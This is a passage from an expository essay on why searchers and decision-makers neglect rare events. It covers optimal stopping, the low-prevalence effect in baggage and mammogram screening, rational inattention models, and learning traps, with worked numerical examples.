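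The laboratory evidence is similarly mixed. Artinger and colleagues report that in a 2011 experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin, participants examined options one by one and stopped at the first one above their aspiration level. In other experiments, people came close to the optimal stopping rule when they could learn from experience. It is therefore fairly clear that people use aspiration levels, but an optimiser would often use them too. It is less clear how people set them.

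An optimiser who stops at 80 has allowed for what the remaining offers might be, so by the definition used here she has no blind spot, whereas a satisficer who stops there may have no idea what she is giving up.

### Why an optimal searcher misses rare things

When a search finds nothing, the agent needs some other reason to stop. Suppose a target is present with probability p, and each sweep of the area has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. After n sweeps without success, the chance that the next one will find it is

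½ · p(½)ⁿ / (p(½)ⁿ + 1 − p).

The searcher continues while the chance that the next sweep will find the target is more than 4%. This rule is right if finding the target is worth 25 times as much as a sweep costs. She doesn't need to plan further ahead, because each failed sweep makes success on the next one less likely.

If p is 0.5, the chance of success starts at 25% and falls to 17%, 10%, 5.6% and then 2.9%. She stops after four sweeps and misses 6% of targets. If p is 0.1, the chance starts at 5% and falls to 2.6% after one sweep, so she stops and misses 50% of targets. If p is 0.01, the first sweep has only a 0.5% chance of success, so she doesn't search and misses every target.

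In a thousand searches, she misses about 31 targets when p is 0.5, 50 when it is 0.1, and 10 when it is 0.01. In the last case there are only ten targets, and she misses them all because looking for them would take more effort than they are worth to her. If the target is valuable enough, searching is worthwhile even when p is 0.01. A first sweep is justified if finding the target is worth more than 200 sweeps, and a fourth if it is worth more than about 1,600.

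Her policy is optimal only if she has the right values for p and for the worth of a target. If she thinks p is 0.01 when it is really 0.1, she won't search at all, although she should make one sweep, so she won't find anything that could correct her estimate.

### Rare targets in visual search

In the baggage-screening experiment described earlier, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed a larger share of the targets when fewer bags contained one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later studies that found this pattern, now called the low-prevalence effect, with simple shapes and letters, moving displays, driving hazards, skin lesions and mammograms (breast X-rays). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

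The effect matters because many real searches are for targets much rarer than those in a typical experiment. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), screening finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. The paper also distinguishes these searches from older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for brief signals. A mammogram stays in view until the radiologist chooses to move on, so a tumour can't vanish before she looks at it.

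*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most 10% of images contain one. It gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The last two figures are poor measures of the effect of rarity, because tumours can be faint and people carrying weapons through airports try to hide them.

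In the 2005 experiment, making targets rare increased misses much less than it would for an optimal searcher. Suppose that finding a target is worth 500 sweeps to the searcher in the example. When 1% of bags contain a target, she makes two sweeps and misses 25% of targets, close to the participants' 30%. When half the bags contain one, she makes eight sweeps and misses only 0.4%, whereas the participants missed 7%. Her miss rate is more than sixty times as high when targets are rare, but the participants' was only about four times as high, so optimal stopping alone does not explain the results. Part of the explanation may be that people overlook some targets however long they search, while the model assumes that every sweep has the same chance of success.

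Psychologists have proposed several other explanations. The simplest is that people give up too early. When almost every bag is safe, a quick "no" is nearly always right, so they learn to say it sooner. If this were the only cause, making them take longer should help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a set of experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect. Forcing participants to respond more slowly did not increase the number of rare targets they found.

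Another possibility is that people see the target but demand stronger evidence before they say yes. This would be reasonable up to a point. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and a proportion p of bags contain a target, an observer should say yes only if what she sees is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely with a target as without one. That threshold is 1 when half the bags contain a target and 99 when 1% do. Only one of the seven changes helped, which was inserting short runs of trials with many targets and telling participants whether they were right. Participants then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if they had become more willing to say yes.

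Some misses may be errors of movement. After pressing "no" hundreds of times, a participant may press it again before she has taken in what she saw. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, this accounts for the effect in some circumstances. This explanation seems less likely for a radiologist writing a report, who has more time to correct herself.

*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) also argues against early stopping as the reason people miss rare targets, at least in displays that keep changing. An activation threshold is how strongly an item must stand out before the observer examines it. If this threshold rises when targets are rare, people could search for just as long but examine fewer items.

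Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they imply different kinds of failure. Somebody who stops early, or doesn't examine the item, never takes the target into account. If she does this regularly, she has a blind spot for rare targets. Somebody who examines a knife and decides it is probably an umbrella has made an error of judgement, but the data count both failures as misses.

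*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. The stopping calculation broadly predicts this, since a more valuable target justifies a longer search. However, prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) still describes the low-prevalence effect as hard to reduce.

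### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for what happened to the inspector after she found the worn belt. Once a radiologist has found one abnormality, she is less likely to detect a second. For example, she might find a broken rib and miss a small tumour on the same image that she would have noticed if the rib had been intact.

Researchers measure the effect by comparing how often people find a target when it is the only one with how often they find it after finding another. They need the first figure because the second target may simply be harder to see. Psychologists who study the effect outside radiology call it "subsequent search misses", which is a better name because it doesn't assume a cause. The reader may stop looking because she is satisfied, but she may also keep looking less effectively. For example, remembering the first abnormality may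 take up some of her attention, or she may be looking for others that resemble it. Recording her eye movements could help distinguish these explanations, since a reader who stopped early would often not have looked at the second abnormality.

Accuracy for second targets does not always drop. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* (2022) found no drop in either of its two experiments, although the second used the standard design. In that experiment, people searched for categories of object instead of specific objects, and some targets were more typical of their category than others. The effect may therefore depend on what people are searching for, and these results are little guide to its size among radiologists.

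Whether stopping after the first find is a mistake depends on how often abnormalities occur together. The searcher who continues while her next sweep has more than a 4% chance of success should make up to four more sweeps if a first find means a 50% chance of a second target. If the chance of a second target is only 1%, she should stop at once. A radiologist who has found one injury from a car crash has good reason to expect others, so the first find should usually lead her to search longer.

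## Ignoring on purpose when attention is costly

A searcher may rationally decide not to search at all after weighing the effort of another sweep against the chance that it will find something. The economic theory of rational inattention extends this comparison to every kind of information an agent could gather. In this theory, an agent chooses what to learn by weighing the value of information against the attention it requires, and may ignore some things entirely. If the theory is right, the inspector who decided long ago that valves weren't worth checking may not have made a mistake.

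### Paying for information

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that people act on what they observe through a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information in a given time. Later models often replace this fixed limit with a penalty. The agent can learn as much as it likes, but each unit of information reduces its utility by λ.

The unit comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

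H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

With base-2 logarithms, a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Whether an event with a 1% chance will happen has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because the agent is already nearly sure that it won't. The mutual information between what the agent learns and the true state of the world is how much the agent expects learning to reduce the entropy of its beliefs about that state. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), describe this reduction as proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions the agent would have to ask.

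In Matějka and McKay's model, an agent must choose one of several actions without knowing their exact payoffs. It decides what to find out, learns the answer, and takes the action that then seems best. It can ask about anything, in any detail, and it maximises its expected payoff minus λ times the mutual information. In one example, a commuter chooses between a train of known speed and two buses that may be fast or slow. If she knows that the buses are equally fast, she can ignore one of them. If she knows that exactly one is fast, and that the train is no better than a bus picked at random, she can ignore the train and try to find out which bus to take.

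Matějka and McKay prove that an agent following the best strategy chooses action i with probability

p_i e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j p_j e^(v_j/λ),

where v_i is what action i would actually pay and p_i is how often the agent takes action i overall, averaged across all the situations it thinks possible. When attention is cheap, the actual payoffs dominate and the agent rarely makes a serious mistake. When attention is expensive, the agent relies more on its prior beliefs, which enter through the p_i. If p_i is zero, the whole expression is zero, so the agent never takes action i even in a situation where it would be by far the best.

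### Options the agent never considers

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, worked out which actions have a p_i of zero. They call the remaining actions the consideration set, a term from marketing research for the products a shopper actually compares. An action a is outside the set when

E[ e^(v_a/λ) / Σ_j p_j e^(v_j/λ) ] ≤ 1,

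where E is the average over all possible situations, weighted by the agent's prior beliefs.

In one of their examples, a shopper faces ten products, exactly one of which is good. The good one is worth 1 and the others nothing. She thinks the first product is the most likely to be good, and each later one is 0.8 times as likely as the one before. With λ at 1, she considers only the first three. She learns nothing about the other seven, although there is a 45% chance that the good product is among them. She also makes mistakes among those three, and whichever she picks has only a 31% chance of being good. If attention takes less effort (a lower λ), she considers more products and chooses better among them.

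The same condition can tell the inspector when to ignore a possible failure. Suppose a machine will fail today with probability q. The failure costs 10 if she has ignored it, while a precaution costs 1 and prevents the whole loss. Before deciding, she can investigate as thoroughly or as roughly as she likes, at a price of λ per unit of information. She never considers the precaution when

q·e^(9/λ) + (1 − q)·e^(−1/λ) ≤ 1.

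The first term covers the case in which the machine fails, where the precaution saves 10 and costs 1, for a gain of 9. In the second term the machine keeps working, so the precaution wastes 1. The exponentials give extra weight to the large gain because an inspector who can investigate can save the precaution for days when a failure looks likely. As λ rises, this extra weight shrinks, and in the limit the condition becomes 9q − (1 − q) ≤ 0, or q ≤ 10%, which is the usual break-even point for someone who can't investigate.

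| Price of information (λ) | Never considers the precaution if q is below | Always takes it without investigating if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 40% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 21% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 15% |

These prices assume that information is measured using natural logarithms, so when λ is 2, answering an even-odds question costs about 1.4. As attention becomes more expensive, both ignored regions grow, and the inspector investigates only when q is close to 10%, where she is least sure what to do. Suppose q is 0.4% and λ is 2. Knowing for certain whether the machine will fail would save her 0.036 a day on average, but the information would cost 0.052. A rougher investigation would cost less, but the condition guarantees that none would save her more than it costs.

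Above the threshold, her attention increases gradually. With λ at 2, she takes the precaution before 92% of failures when q is 5%, before 57% when it is 1%, and before 12% when it is 0.5%. She therefore misses a larger share of failures as they become rarer, as did the people searching for rare targets in baggage.

Raising the cost of attention doesn't always shrink the consideration set. Caplin and colleagues give an example with one safe option that yields 5.5 and five risky ones that are each equally likely to yield 10 or nothing. With the attention cost λ at 1, the agent considers all six and takes the safe option when it learns that the risky ones are probably all bad. With λ at 2, finding that out is no longer worthwhile, so the agent ignores the safe option. With λ at 20, the safe option returns as a choice that requires no information, and at 30 the agent considers nothing else. An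 observer who saw the agent ignore the safe option couldn't tell from this alone whether the attention cost had risen or fallen.

### Judging the program and not the decision

Rational inattention puts a price on information but none on calculation. Computer scientists have approached the problem from the other side. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start with a machine of a given speed and memory and ask which program would do best on it. If L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is how well program l performs on it in a class of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is the one that maximises

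V(l, M, E) over all l in L_M.

When a program is judged by its overall performance, a good program may make a decision that looks foolish on its own. Suppose a factory's computer can run a fast program that watches only the motors, or a slower one that also watches the valves. The motors overheat 20 times a year, and each missed case causes a loss of 10. The fast program misses 5% of these cases and the slow one 20%, so the yearly losses from motors are 10 and 40. A valve leaks once in thirty years and causes a loss of 100, or about 3.3 a year, which only the slow program can prevent. The fast program is better, with total losses of 13.3 a year instead of 40. The slow program would do better on the day a valve leaks, but the factory has no program that watches the valves and also catches as many overheating motors as the fast one.

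Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, apply a similar standard to people. A researcher lists the mental procedures a person could use to solve a problem, estimates the time and effort each takes, and works out which gives the best expected result after a deduction for that time and effort. She then compares this procedure with what people do, and revises her assumptions if they don't match. The method can explain why an apparently careless shortcut is sensible. But nobody observes the size of the deduction directly, so a researcher who can adjust it freely could make almost any lapse look optimal. To guard against this, she should estimate the deductions from one task and test them on another.

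### Having the facts but not combining them

Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), in *Getting the Picture*, describe a different limit. Their agent can store any number of facts but can combine only a few at a time.

In their example, Mr. Green must decide whether to sell an asset this year or next. He has a capital gain of $400,000, and his other income is $100,000 this year and $200,000 next year. The ordinary tax is 30% of income plus 15% of the gain. The minimum tax is 25% of combined income and gain above $100,000. Each year he pays whichever tax is larger. He pays $160,000 over the two years if he sells this year, and $155,000 if he waits. He knows all the numbers and rules, but few people could see the answer just by reading them. He might notice that the ordinary tax on the gain is 15% in either year, conclude that the timing makes no difference, and sell now. This shortcut ignores the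 minimum tax and would cost him $5,000.

If a conclusion depends on s facts and the agent can combine L of them at once, it needs at least

(s − 1)/(L − 1)

steps, rounded up. Each step replaces up to L facts with a single new one and so removes L − 1 from the pile. Mr. Green's decision depends on eleven facts, seven of them numbers. He needs one step if he can combine all eleven, three if he can combine five, and ten if he can combine only two. The formula assumes that he has a concept for every intermediate result. Somebody without a concept such as "the amount subject to the minimum tax" may need more steps or may never reach the answer.

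Agents who take shortcuts can also make the same mistake every time. In another of Akerlof and colleagues' examples, a shopper named Mr. Green compares two suits on five attributes. The first suit scores 10 against 2 on one attribute but trails by one to five points on each of the others, so it totals 28 and the second suit totals 29. If he can think about only two scores at a time, the first suit's one big lead persuades him more than any of the second suit's smaller leads, and he may choose the worse suit whenever he chooses at all. The support for this theory comes from earlier experiments that other theories can also explain. But the paper identifies a kind of neglect that making information easier to get wouldn't cure. In Matějka and McKay's model, an agent always takes the best action when λ is zero, meaning that information takes no effort to get, whereas Mr. Green already has all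 the information without effort and may still choose the worse suit.

He has a blind spot for the minimum tax if he regularly leaves it out when he thinks about timing, even though he could recite the rule. If he works through the tax but gets the sum wrong, he has made a calculation error instead.

### The case for rational neglect

Rational inattention and bounded optimality both support an argument that some neglect is a good thing:

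1. Attention is scarce, so attending to one thing means attending less to others or paying some other cost.
2. The agent can estimate what attention to something is worth before paying it.
3. The agent's prior beliefs cover the things it ignores, and are roughly right about how likely and how serious they are.
4. So the agent does best by ignoring whatever is worth less than the attention it would take.

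Attention is widely accepted to be scarce. When the argument's other premises also hold, there is a strong case for ignoring some things on purpose, as with the web crawler that should never visit its fastest-changing page. An agent that does this will miss events, sometimes with serious consequences, but these misses are not blind spots because the agent allowed for them when it decided where to look.

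The argument is much weaker when the agent must itself estimate the value of attention, or when its beliefs about what it ignores are poor.

### Thinking about what to think about

Discovering that a precaution isn't worth considering seems to require considering it, because somebody has to put its cost, the size of the loss and the chance of failure into the condition above. If the inspector repeats this calculation for each machine every morning, she may use more attention than she saves. She could first decide whether the calculation is worth doing, but that decision also takes thought, and so does deciding whether to make it. Radner's seller faced the same regress when she tried to decide how long to spend learning about the market.

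A regress of this kind doesn't always stop the agent from acting. Suppose that deciding how much to think about a problem takes a tenth of the effort of thinking about it, deciding how long to spend on that decision takes a tenth of that, and so on. All the extra levels add only a ninth to the original effort. But if each level takes as much effort as the one below it, the agent never starts on the problem. Choosing what to learn can easily be harder than the choice it is meant to help with, because the agent has to compare all the things it might find out and what it would do in each case.

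Akerlof and colleagues' limit makes the estimate harder still. To decide whether valves are worth her attention, the inspector needs to combine the chance of a leak, the damage it would do, the cost of preventing it and the effort of finding out. If she can combine only two facts at a time, that takes three steps. She may be tempted to leave out the damage and decide only on the basis that valves hardly ever leak.

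Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, reply that the theory doesn't require people to solve the problem each time. They treat it as an "as-if" model, which describes how people behave once they have a good strategy. A person may work out the strategy once and use it for years, learn it gradually from experience, or get it from evolution. A manager who reads hundreds of job applications a day knows which lines to look at and doesn't decide again for each applicant.

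This is a good reply for decisions people repeat often. Suppose the inspector's machine fails on 4% of days and λ is 2. If she ignores it, she loses 0.40 a day on average. With the best strategy, her losses, precautions and attention together come to 0.29 a day. Even if working out the strategy took 5 in the same units, the savings would make up for that in about seven weeks. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that the theory fits new, one-time decisions less well. For example, they think a driver is unlikely to quickly pick out exactly the information she needs when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins.

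The reply is also weaker when failures are rare, even if the decision comes up every day. An inspector who learns by trial and error needs errors to learn from. If a machine fails on 0.4% of days, it fails once every 250 days on average, so she may need several years to tell a good strategy from a poor one.

Bounded optimality offers another way to avoid the problem, since the agent doesn't have to choose its own program. An engineer can decide in advance that the factory's computer will ignore the valves, so the computer never has to compute whether it should. The engineer then faces the difficulty instead, and she also has limited time and may not find the best program. Russell and Subramanian define a weaker standard, which a program meets if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does as well as the best program would on the original machine for sufficiently hard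 problems. This standard is easier for her to meet, but she still has to know what environments the program will face.

### Rare disasters and poor priors

An agent can leave an event out of its beliefs altogether. If the inspector leaves out the failure, q is zero and the left side of her condition is e^(−1/λ), which is less than 1 for any positive λ. She will therefore never consider the precaution, even if finding out about the failure would take almost no effort. She isn't ignoring the failure on purpose, because she never weighed whether it deserved her attention.

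Perhaps more often, the agent includes the event but gives it too low a probability. Suppose the inspector thinks the machine fails on 0.4% of days when it really fails on 4%, and λ is 2. She ignores the risk and is unprepared for every failure. If she had known the true figure, she would have taken the precaution before 90% of them. Her mistaken belief makes the precaution look like a bad bet and makes it look pointless to find out more.

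Such mistakes are easy to make about rare events. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 74% chance of not appearing in a thirty-year record. Someone relying on the record alone usually could not distinguish it from a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance each year.

Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that the rational inattention model works just as well when the agent's prior is wrong, though they acknowledge that a wrong prior can do more harm in this model because it also misdirects attention. The objection that real people don't have accurate priors therefore doesn't prevent the model from predicting what they will do, but it still counts against the claim that their neglect is optimal. An inspector who ignores a machine because she is badly wrong about it has made the best choice given her beliefs, but those beliefs create a blind spot for the machine's failures.

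They also claim that the theory explains when people and governments prepare too little for rare events such as a financial crisis or a pandemic. The standard measure of cost fits this claim poorly. With λ at 2, the inspector ignores a failure that costs 10 if its chance is below about 1 in 230. If the failure costs 20, the threshold falls to 1 in 34,000, and if it costs 50, to about 1 in 110 billion. An agent with correct beliefs would therefore investigate even moderately large disasters that are too unlikely for any real person to think about.

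Measuring the cost of attention by entropy gives questions about rare events a very low cost. Asking whether something with a 1% chance will happen costs 0.08 times as much as asking an even-odds question. In practice, an inspector would have to cover many machines with one question to get a cost that low, such as by asking whether any of a hundred is about to fail. If she has to walk over and examine each machine, a look costs about the same however unlikely the failure. Suppose a look costs 0.1 and shows for certain whether the machine will fail. She should then ignore a failure that costs 10 if its chance is below 1.1%, one that costs 20 if it is below 0.5%, and one that costs 50 if it is below 0.2%. Larger losses still deserve more attention, but the thresholds fall far more slowly than they do when the cost is based on entropy.

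Maćkowiak and colleagues defend entropy as a convenient benchmark and say that many of the theory's general predictions would hold under a different measure, but they also report evidence against it. In a 1977 experiment by Shaw and Shaw, people made more errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place, whereas under an entropy cost the errors should not depend on how usual the place is. Telling 49 balls from 51 is also much harder than telling 10 from 90, although each is a single yes-or-no question. They suggest that entropy suits cases where people can ask for exactly the information they want, and suits perception less well. The general prediction that people attend more when more is at stake doesn't depend on the measure. But the measure does affect whether it is rational to ignore a particular disaster, because changing it can move the threshold for ignoring the disaster from 1 in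 500 to 1 in 110 billion.

A defender could instead add a catch-all to the agent's beliefs, such as a 2% chance of some fault the inspector has never thought of. This could justify a precaution that works against many faults, such as a master tap that shuts off all the water. But she can't estimate the value of investigating the unknown fault, because the catch-all doesn't specify which machine to check or what to look for.

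## Why neglected information tends to stay neglected

An inspector who underrates valves can work in a factory for years without correcting her mistake, because she skips the valves on her rounds. When a leaking valve ruins a motor, she therefore records it as "motor failure". After ten years, her log has many entries about motors and none about valves, which she may take as further evidence that valves don't matter.

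### Neglect that confirms itself

The economist Joshua Schwartzstein published a model of this process in 2014. Unlike in rational inattention, the agent has to learn from experience what is worth attending to, and it learns only from what it noticed.

Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, apply the model to a farmer who works many plots over two seasons. His profit from a plot is

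y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_N(x_N) + noise,

where x_j is the level at which he sets input j, such as the spacing of his plants. He thinks that some inputs matter and that others make no difference at any level. If he attends to an input, he pays a cost, chooses its level and remembers it. If he doesn't, its level varies at random and he has no record of it.

Suppose attending to an input reduces the farmer's first-season payoff by 1, and he expects to gain 20 in the second season if the input turns out to matter. He should attend to it if he thinks the chance that it matters is above 5%. If he puts the chance at 4%, he ignores the input and starts the second season with no record to learn from, so his estimate stays at 4%. He would have done the same if the right level of the input had really been worth 500 to him, because his decision depends only on his beliefs. His loss can therefore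 be far larger than the 1 he saved. An agent that knew which inputs were worth attending to would never lose more by ignoring one than it saved.

The farmer in this model knows the input exists but thinks it is unimportant. Hanna and colleagues give the example of doctors who dismissed hand-washing long after others had suggested a link with the deaths of mothers in childbirth.

Neglect is also more likely when there are more things to attend to. If each input matters with probability p, and the farmer recognises an important input with probability q, the chance that he underrates at least one important input is

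1 − (1 − p(1 − q))^N.

Suppose one input in five matters and an agent recognises 90% of those that do. The chance of underrating at least one important input is 18% with ten inputs and 64% with fifty.

Because the farmer sets the neglected input carelessly, he tries many levels of it without meaning to, so his plots already contain the data he needs. The model therefore predicts that a table showing his profit at each level should help him, while more data of the same kind should not.

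### Seaweed farmers and the size of their pods

Hanna and colleagues tested this prediction in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, where the farmers they surveyed had been growing seaweed for 18 years on average. A farmer there cuts seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, ties them to lines in shallow water and harvests them about five weeks later.

Of 489 farmers, 86% couldn't say how large their pods usually were, and 87% wouldn't guess the best size. Only 1% or 2% couldn't answer similar questions about the distances between pods or lines. One possible reason is that the distances are still visible at harvest but a pod's original size is not, so a farmer would have to remember that size for weeks to connect it with the yield.

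The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 of them, the farmer cut pods as usual, and the researchers sorted these into small, medium and large and planted each group on separate lines. For the other 52, the researchers planted pods of set weights, including some outside the farmer's usual range. The farmers watched or helped with the planting, weighing and recording.

In the sorting trial, the median farmer could expect to earn 7% more by always using his best size instead of his average one, and the gap between his best and worst sizes was 23%. In the trial with set weights, the expected gain over the average size was 38%. These are forecasts that assume steady prices, and nobody measured the farmers' later incomes. The 7% is the best guide to what they lost by neglecting their own data, because the 38% may include gains from sizes they had never tried. Even the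 7% is probably a little high, since the best of three noisy averages tends to look better than it is. By contrast, most farmers already left about 15 cm between pods, which did better than 20 cm for 80% of those who tested both.

Taking part in the trial did not significantly change the size of the farmers' pods. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of his own results and told him which size had earned the most. By the next survey, about two months later, the participants' pods had grown by about 7 g while a comparison group's had shrunk by about 2 g, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Since the start of the study, pods in both groups had shrunk, the participants' by about 7 g less, but that difference was only marginally significant. Average pod size is also a crude measure of whether farmers followed their results, because some farmers' results favored smaller pods.

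The farmers could have been following advice instead of noticing a pattern, but only about 10% had said beforehand that they would change their methods on the recommendation of the government or a charity, while about 40% said they would because of results from other plots. The farmers also had less reason to study the raw results, because they knew during the trial that a summary was coming. The experiment therefore shows fairly clearly that the summary changed what farmers did, but less clearly why. The survey and the trials together are stronger evidence for the model, since the farmers did badly on the input they couldn't describe and well on one they could. With only two inputs to compare, though, this might be a coincidence.

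### How a false belief survives unlimited data

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, ask when an agent with a wrong model of the world will eventually discover that it is wrong. Their agent attends only to what its model says is useful for its decisions, which they call channeled attention. It would discover the error if it attended to everything. It abandons its model only when what it has noticed is far more likely under some alternative. Let n be everything the agent has noticed so far, M its model, and T the truth. The test is what happens to

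P(n | M) / P(n | T)

as time goes on. If there is some chance that the ratio falls towards zero, the error is unstable, because the agent may discover it. Otherwise the error is "attentionally stable" and can last forever.

Suppose a patient recovers quickly from half her colds, whether or not she takes a certain medicine. She is sure that without it she would recover quickly from only one in five, so she tracks only the colds she treats to learn how well it works. Half of them clear up quickly, and she concludes that the medicine adds 30 percentage points to her chance of a quick recovery. If a quick recovery is worth five times the price of the medicine to her, it is worth buying whenever it adds more than 20 points, so she keeps buying it even though it doesn't help.

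The patient could get evidence from her sister, who catches the same colds, recovers at the same rate and never treats them. If she counted twenty of her sister's colds and found ten quick recoveries, that result would be 87 times less likely under her model than under the truth. With fifty out of a hundred, it would be about five billion times less likely. But she has no reason to count them, since she thinks she knows the answer. Her model fits the colds she does count because it allows for the possibility that half of treated colds clear up quickly, so the ratio of their probability under her model to their probability under the truth doesn't fall to zero. Even a complete diary of her sister's colds wouldn't help her unless she had a reason to analyse it.

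This example requires the patient to be certain of her belief about untreated colds. If she thought there was even a tiny chance that it was wrong, she would eventually discover the truth, because the theory assumes that attention takes almost no effort and that she attends to anything she thinks might be useful. When attention takes real effort, she could miss the truth without being certain. The farmer ignored an input because he thought there was only a 4% chance that it mattered.

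### Which errors come to light

According to Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, people are less likely to discover an error if it makes them ignore a relevant distinction than if it makes them draw an irrelevant one. For example, someone who thinks antibiotics work equally well on every infection has no reason to record which infection each patient had. If someone instead thinks an oil works better for people born in spring, they may compare birthdays with results and find no connection.

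People also discover a false hope more easily when they can see that it has failed. A man who believes in a baldness cure will eventually notice that he is still bald. Colds go away on their own, so someone who believes in a cold cure may never notice that it doesn't work.

A large error can be harder to discover than a small one. Suppose the patient is certain that she never recovers quickly without the medicine, when in fact she does half the time. She can keep this belief whatever her goals are, as long as her circumstances stay the same from one cold to the next. If she is instead unsure whether the chance is one in eight or one in four, she is closer to the truth. When the answer affects a decision, she will count how often she recovers quickly without the medicine and find that neither figure fits.

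People are not much more likely to notice an error when it is harmful, because they respond to what they believe is at stake. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that for any wrong model there is some situation in which the error is both harmful and persistent.

For example, suppose a bagel seller chooses the lower of two prices. If she is wrong about how many people buy at that price, her revenue will differ from her forecast, and she will notice when she adds it up for her tax return. But if she is wrong only about how many would buy at the higher price, her revenue will match her forecast every year, however much money she is losing. The example comes from Steven Levitt's study of a real bagel seller, who produced sensible quantities but set poor prices. Levitt blamed the poor prices on a lack of feedback, but Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that he found the mistake in the seller's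 own data.

The seller might do better if she knew less. If she isn't sure whether demand is strong or weak this year, she may have to study sales at both prices, and will then discover that she was wrong about the higher one. If somebody correctly tells her that demand is weak, she no longer needs to look. A 2022 experiment by Esponda and colleagues found something similar. Participants made repeated predictions and saw the results. Those who were told some of the underlying probabilities were less likely to correct the common error of paying too little attention to how frequent an event is in general.

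Delegation can keep an error hidden in the same way. Many shoppers react more strongly to a price rise from $14.99 to $15.00 than to other one-cent rises. A firm whose pricing software ignores this could discover the error by studying its sales, but if it simply follows the software's recommendations, it has no reason to do so.

People do notice some things they consider irrelevant, such as an explosion. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that the errors they describe rarely produce a startling event. The errors appear only in frequencies, and each untreated cold that clears up quickly is unremarkable by itself. The interrupts that Simon described would not help much, since they respond to sudden events and not to a slowly accumulating total. A more serious limit is that the theory mostly shows which errors *can* last. The same wrong model often allows several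 ways of attending to the world, some of which would reveal the error, and the theory doesn't predict how many people will adopt each.

### Learning traps

The patient and the farmers had the relevant data available. A false belief can also keep an agent from getting the data, by leading the agent to avoid situations that would prove the belief wrong. Psychologists call a false belief that lasts for this reason a learning trap.

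The simplest case is the "hot stove effect", which *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* traces to work by Denrell and March in 2001. Suppose a café serves good coffee nine days out of ten, and a newcomer visits on the bad day. She never goes back, so she never finds out that she was unlucky. Attending to too few features can also trap a learner, even without bad luck.

Suppose an agent meets items that are red or blue and spotted or plain, with all four combinations equally common. Taking a red spotted item costs it 3, and taking any other item earns it 1. If the agent records only colour, blue items earn 1 each, while red items average

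(−3 + 1) / 2 = −1.

It therefore takes every blue item, avoids every red one, and earns 0.50 per item it meets. An agent that recorded both features would avoid only the red spotted items and earn 0.75.

The first agent gets no sign that it is missing a third of the available reward. Every blue item gives exactly the reward it expected, and it never suffers a loss. Its belief that red items average −1 is also true. But it wrongly treats all red items as alike, and it could discover this only by taking more of them and looking at their spots.

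*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) tested whether people fall into this trap. In one version of the task, participants decided whether to approach cartoon bees, and the dangerous bees had a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and single wings. When participants learned the outcome only for bees they approached, many settled on a one-feature rule, such as avoiding all bees with two legs. When they also learned what the avoided bees would have done, most found the correct rule.

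The extra feedback on avoided bees may help partly by giving people a reason to attend to a second feature. An agent that recorded only colour would calculate an average of −1 for red items however many results it saw. But it would also see that half of the red items yielded 1, which might prompt it to look for a difference between them. Discussion slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) similarly link the trap to a lack of data and a lack of attention.

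Other remedies have been less successful. Rich and Gureckis report that people still fell into the trap despite several interventions that should have made it less likely. Liu (2025), citing several studies, says the trap persists even when learners have many chances to try the options that would disprove their rule. In a study of 75 people, Liu found that those who attended more selectively, especially early in learning, were more likely to fall into the trap. Random checks would supply the missing results, but an agent could learn from them only if it also recorded the second feature.

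Children seem less prone to the trap. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned more about how the task worked. Each exploratory choice risks a loss, so the children did not necessarily choose better overall.

*Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when the rule changes. Participants did the same kind of task, gaining 1 point for a friendly bee and losing 3 for a dangerous one. In a block of 16 bees, following the correct rule earned 12 points, and following a rule based on one feature earned 8. After four blocks, the researchers changed which bees were dangerous without telling the participants.

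In the coloured-items example, this is like moving the danger from red spotted items to red plain ones. An agent that avoids everything red earns 0.50 before and after, so it gets no sign of the change. In the experiment, 21 people who learned outcomes only for the bees they approached were using a rule of this kind when the change happened. Nineteen were still using it six blocks later, and none of the 21 reported noticing a change. Among people who had found the correct rule from the same limited feedback, 69% noticed. In a second experiment, priming people to expect a change did not help them detect it.

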